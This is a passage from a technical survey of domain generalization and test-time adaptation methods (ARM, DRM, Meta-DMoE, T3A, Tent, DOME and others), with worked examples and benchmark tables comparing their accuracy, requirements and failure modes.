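In a new domain, only the second step and the prediction remain to be done. Pooled training does not give the network this practice, because it never rewards using one input to interpret another.

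A batch of unlabelled characters from one writer can help a model read that writer's ambiguous characters. For example, some people write the letter "a" so that it looks like a "2". The ARM network misread one such "a" as a "2" when given only two characters from the writer, but read it correctly when given 50, including clear examples of both "a" and "2". Over several image tasks, ARM improved accuracy by 1 to 4% compared with earlier methods.

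ARM's failure on the reversed coloured digits in DomainBed shows a limit of this approach. In a batch of 25 images from the reversed domain, there is about a 98% probability that shape and colour would suggest different labels for most of the images, so the batch is likely to contain evidence of the reversal. But colour predicted the label in the same direction in both training domains, so the network had no chance to learn how to use that evidence.

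### When a batch can help

According to Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, a batch can improve predictions only if the task meets two conditions:

- The other inputs reveal something about the domain that the input itself does not.
- The domain reveals something about the label that the input does not.

They prove that both conditions are necessary. The two conditions together are sufficient if the batch identifies the domain completely. Otherwise, what the batch reveals about the domain may be irrelevant to the label.

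A developer can check both conditions on the training domains before building anything elaborate. To check the first, they can train one model to recognise the domain from a single input and another to recognise it from a set of inputs, then compare their accuracy. To check the second, they can compare how accurately a model predicts the label with and without the domain's name as an input.

PACS fails both tests. One picture is enough to tell a sketch from a photograph, and knowing the style doesn't help to name the object. In Office-Home, a set of pictures identifies the style better than one picture, but the style still doesn't help to name the object. Inferring the domain also has no benefit under pure covariate shift once a model has learned the right rule, as in the theory of Zhu and colleagues. This fits DomainBed's results, where a neural version of marginal transfer learning averaged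 68.5% on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, compared with 69.0% for pooled training.

A batch has a second use, which is to warn that a domain is unlike the training domains. Müller and colleagues summarise each batch as a list of numbers and measure its distance from the nearest summaries in the training data. If the distance is above a threshold, they switch from the ordinary model to an invariant one. On the coloured digits, where they took the invariant model as given, this worked almost perfectly:

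| Model | Known domains | Reversed domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 10.2% |
| Invariant (uses shape) | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Switches according to the batch | 84.1% | 73.1% |
| Switches according to one image | 84.0% | 14.0% |

A single image can't reliably trigger the switch, because red and green digits of every shape also occur in the training domains and only their proportions change between domains.

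The warning is useful even without a second model to switch to. Müller and colleagues trained a network to predict bicycle rentals in spring, summer and autumn, then tested it on winter. The squared error rose from 2.1 to 5.7, and access to a batch hardly helped. But the batch summary separated winter from the other seasons perfectly (AUC 100%), while features of single inputs barely separated them (58%).

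### Choosing a training domain's predictor

Domain-specific risk minimisation (DRM) has one head per training domain, as D3G does, but chooses among them using only the input. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, base it on the *adaptivity gap*. For training domain i, with correct rule f_i, the gap is

$$\text{gap}_i=P_{\text{new}}\big(f_i(x)\neq f_{\text{new}}(x)\big)$$

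This gap is the share of new inputs that domain i's rule, f_i, gets wrong. As in the proof of Ben-David and colleagues' bound, a predictor's error is at most this gap plus the share of inputs where the predictor disagrees with f_i. Copying the rule with the smallest gap therefore gives the lowest bound on error.

Nobody can measure the gap without labels from the new domain. DRM assumes instead that the more confident a head is, the smaller its gap. Confidence here means low entropy, where the entropy of head k's class probabilities p_kc is

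$$H_k=-\sum_c p_{kc}\log p_{kc}$$

Suppose a sketch could show a dog or a horse, and the heads come from art, cartoons and photographs. DRM handles it as follows:

1. The shared extractor turns the sketch into features.
2. The three heads give "dog" a probability of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2.
3. Their entropies are 0.33, 0.61 and 0.50.
4. Each head gets a weight proportional to 1/H_k^γ. With γ = 1, the weights are 0.46, 0.24 and 0.30.
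5. The weighted average for "dog" is 0.55.

Averaging the heads equally would give 0.47, so the weighting changes the answer from horse to dog. A larger γ moves the result towards the output of the most confident head, which is 0.9 here.

A head's confidence sometimes indicates how well it suits a new domain. Among heads trained on handwritten digits rotated by different angles, the most confident on upright digits was the one trained at 15°, the closest available angle. On PACS, weighting the heads by confidence gave 86.6% accuracy, compared with 84.0% for pooled training and 81.2% for an equal average of the heads. In D3G's tests, however, equal averages beat pooled training, perhaps because D3G also trains each head on other domains' examples.

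But a head can be confident and wrong. For example, suppose one head is trained on the 80% domain of the coloured digits and another on the reversed domain, and colour is right 90% of the time in the new domain. For a red 2, shape suggests label 0 and colour suggests label 1. A well-trained head from the 80% domain gives label 1 a probability of 57%, while the head from the reversed domain gives label 0 a probability of 96%. The second head gets more weight because it is more confident, although label 1 is right for 75% of such digits in the new domain.

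The problem can be worse for inputs unlike any in the training data, because a linear head's score keeps growing as a feature grows. If the feature's weight is 2, the head is 88% confident when the feature equals 1 and almost 100% confident when it equals 5, even if no training example went beyond 1. The most confident head may then be the one with the largest weight on an unfamiliar feature.

There may also be no suitable head to choose. When the new domain is the digits with the link between colour and label reversed, both heads come from domains where the link is not reversed. DRM scored 43.1% there, above the 28.7% of pooled training but below the 50% expected from guessing. Its settings were those that did best on labelled images from the test domain, so a user without such labels would probably get a lower score.

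### Learning how to combine experts

Zhong, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-DMoE*, learn the combination instead of relying on confidence. They train a complete network, or expert, on each training domain. For a new domain, they then proceed in four steps:

1. Pass a small unlabelled batch through all the experts to get their features.
2. Combine the features with an aggregator, a small transformer that compares the experts' features with each other.
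3. Move the features of a separate student network towards the combined ones with one gradient step.
4. Discard the experts and use the student for the rest of the domain.

Zhong and colleagues train the aggregator on the training domains, replacing the features from the current domain's own expert with zeros because a new domain will have no expert of its own. Without this masking, the aggregator could learn just to recognise the domain and copy its expert. On wildlife photographs from new cameras, masking raised accuracy from 74.1% to 77.2%, but macro F1 fell from 35.1 to 34.0.

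A separate expert for every domain can require too many resources. The 243 training cameras shared ten experts, each covering about 24 cameras. The batch could be small, since increasing it from 2 to 24 images raised accuracy by less than one point and macro F1 by 2.5.

The method needs the trained expert models but not their data, so a hospital could contribute a model without sharing patient records. The aggregator learns only from the training domains, so its combination of experts may be wrong for a very different domain.

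### Adjusting the classifier during use

A model can also adapt without domain-specific parts. The last layer of an ordinary classifier holds one list of weights per class, which acts as a template, and an image goes to the class whose template matches its features best. The templates come from the training domains and may not fit a new one. Iwasawa and Matsuo (2021), in *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization*, replace them with prototypes built from the test images. Their method, T3A, works like this:

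1. Start a collection for each class, containing only its original template, scaled to length 1.
2. When an image arrives, compute its features and let the original classifier guess the class.
3. Scale the features to length 1 and add them to that class's collection.
4. Keep only the M members of each collection with the lowest entropy.
5. Average each collection to get the class's prototype.
6. Assign the image to the class whose prototype matches its features best.

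For example, two classes might have templates (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the new domain, four images of the first class have features (1, 0), but four of the second have moved to (0.6, 0.8). The original classifier still gets all eight right. It puts a new image at (0.75, 0.66) in the first class, because 0.75 is greater than 0.66. If T3A keeps every image, it adds the new one to the first class's collection, and the prototypes become (0.96, 0.11) and (0.48, 0.84). The image's matches with these prototypes are 0.79 and 0.91, so T3A still assigns it to the second class.

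T3A raised the accuracy of pooled training from 68.6% to 70.1% over four DomainBed datasets. Part of the improvement on PACS made up for a weak baseline, which scored 83.6% in these experiments and 85.5% in DomainBed. T3A improved average accuracy by 0.6 to 2.2 points for all ten pretrained networks that Iwasawa and Matsuo tried. Replacing the standard 50-layer network with the best of the ten raised accuracy by 7.8 points.

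### How adaptation can harm a model

Other methods adjust more of the network. Tent, one of the best known, changes the normalisation layers, which rescale each feature by its mean and spread in the current batch. It updates them by gradient steps that make the predictions more confident. Other methods train on the model's own guesses as if they were labels. SHOT combines both ideas and adds a reward for using all the classes. Iwasawa and Matsuo compared them on one network, with settings chosen on the training domains:

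| Method | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 74.3 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 45.8 |
| T3A | 76.0 | 85.1 | 68.2 | 44.6 |
| Tent | 75.4 | 87.0 | 66.9 | 42.6 |
| Training on its own guesses | 63.4 | 80.1 | 61.3 | 36.8 |
| SHOT | 61.6 | 84.8 | 68.0 | 34.6 |

Every method lost accuracy on the wildlife camera images in Terra Incognita, and two lost more than 10 points on VLCS. These losses could have several causes.

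Lowering entropy reinforces the model's confident errors. If the model gives a fox a 70% probability of being a dog, the update raises that probability. In the extreme case, the model predicts the same class for every image with complete confidence, which makes the entropy zero.

Small batches give poor estimates of the mean and spread. In the DRM experiments on PACS, Tent scored 85.6% with batches of 32 images and 84.0% with batches of 8, compared with 83.2% for the same network without adaptation.

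Batches from a single class cause a different error. If one feature detects stripes and every image in the batch shows a zebra, subtracting the batch mean removes the stripe signal from all of them. T3A doesn't normalise by batch, but it has a related weakness. If a camera photographs only deer for a week, the only images T3A adds to its fox collection are deer that the model mistook for foxes. SHOT rewards the model for using all the classes, which is also counterproductive when most of them are absent and may be why it did so badly on wildlife.

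*DOME* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent comparison. The tests use ImageNet-C, which adds 15 kinds of damage such as blur and fog to photographs, and two collections of artworks, sketches and similar images. DeYO is a later entropy-based method, and FOA adapts without gradient steps.

| Method | ImageNet-C, average | ImageNet-C, fog | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
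| No adaptation | 55.5 | 65.7 | 59.2 | 44.9 |
| Tent | 59.6 | 2.3 | 63.9 | 49.1 |
| DeYO | 66.4 | 69.5 | 68.7 | 50.3 |
| FOA | 66.3 | 73.4 | 63.3 | 49.9 |
| DOME | 66.7 | 72.7 | 68.7 | 53.9 |

Tent improved the average by 4 points but failed almost completely on fog, probably because its predictions collapsed onto a few classes. The newer methods avoided that failure and gained about 11 points on average.

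### Encoding the domain of a single image

DOME, the last method in the table, first produces a description of each image's domain. Xu and colleagues trained its encoder, which builds on CLIP, on images from 25 domains with domain labels but no class labels. They keep one list of numbers per domain and update it slowly as images from that domain come in:

$$p_{\text{domain}}\leftarrow 0.9\,p_{\text{domain}}+0.1\,d_{\text{image}}$$

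The slow average keeps what the images of a domain share, such as brush strokes, and cancels out what differs, such as the animal in the picture. A penalty pushes most of the numbers in the domain's list towards zero. The encoder learns to predict this list from a single image of the domain. During training it also receives the domain's name, but Xu and colleagues hide the name 20% of the time so that the encoder can work without it later.

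In use, a small network turns the description into a scale and a shift for the features in each layer of the classifier. The system then adapts much as Tent does, with an added term that keeps the predictions spread over many classes. This adaptation alone gave an accuracy of 62.9% on ImageNet-R and 49.9% on ImageNet-Sketch. Adding the encoder raised these to 68.7% and 53.9%.

The encoder's training data included the same 15 kinds of damage as ImageNet-C, applied to other photographs, so the ImageNet-C result does not test new domains. ImageNet-R provides better evidence because ten of its styles were new to the encoder, while five were in its training data. A version of DOME that first adapts to the whole test set improved on the unadapted classifier by about 9 points in the known styles and about 10 in the new ones, counting each style equally. DOME gained only 1.1 points in the transfer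 from photographs to infographics, which were also new to the encoder.

By the criteria of Müller and colleagues, a description computed from one image can't add information about the label, because the classifier already has that image. So DOME's benefit must come from knowledge the classifier lacks, which the encoder has from CLIP and from its own 25 domains. With a stronger classifier, the large version of DINOv2, a plain average of CLIP features from the test domain gave 80.6% on ImageNet-R, and DOME gave 81.3%.

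### Unlabelled data during training

Models can also train on unlabelled data. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets. They tested methods that match features between domains, methods that train a model on its own predicted labels, and extra pretraining on unlabelled data. Many did no better than training on the pooled labelled data alone.

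The only clear successes were on tissue slides and FMoW. The methods that worked there relied on altered copies of images, for example with different colours, and there is no equally good way to alter a text or a molecule. Further pretraining on unlabelled text did not help with reviews or online comments.

Newer methods do better in some cases, but they use the data differently. The clearest example is the similarity weights that Jiang and colleagues computed from unlabelled images from each new wildlife camera. The WILDS extension could not have shown such a gain, because its unlabelled wildlife images came from 3,215 cameras outside the test set. Images from more cameras help a network learn general features, but they don't show which animals pass a particular camera. The past reviews that Zhu and colleagues used as context helped much less than the similarity weights.

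### What each approach requires

| Approach | Needed for training | Needed from the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata (D3G, DI-ERM) | Domain labels, and usually metadata for every domain | Its metadata |
| Batch as context (marginal transfer learning, ARM) | Domain labels | A batch known to come from one domain |
| Choice by confidence (DRM) | Domain labels | Only the input itself |
| Adjustment during use (T3A, Tent) | Nothing extra | A stream of inputs |

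Unlike metadata, a batch takes time to collect, which matters little for a page of handwriting but a lot for the first patient at a new clinic. Using a method without metadata also still requires knowing which inputs come from the same domain, because if a batch mixes slides from two hospitals, its summary describes neither hospital.

Computing time varies widely between methods. DRM took 10.7 milliseconds per image on PACS, compared with 9.8 for pooled training. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, Tent took 8.7 milliseconds, DOME took 17.6, and CoTTA, which updates the whole network, took 395. T3A adds almost no computing time because it changes only the last layer, but it works only for classification and has no obvious equivalent for predicting a number such as household wealth. D3G and DI-ERM can predict such numbers without modification.

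Another drawback, as Iwasawa and Matsuo point out, is that nobody can fully test a model in advance if it keeps changing during use. A developer with metadata can fix the predictor for a new hospital and check how it behaves before the hospital opens, whereas with T3A the diagnosis for a slide can depend on which slides came before it.
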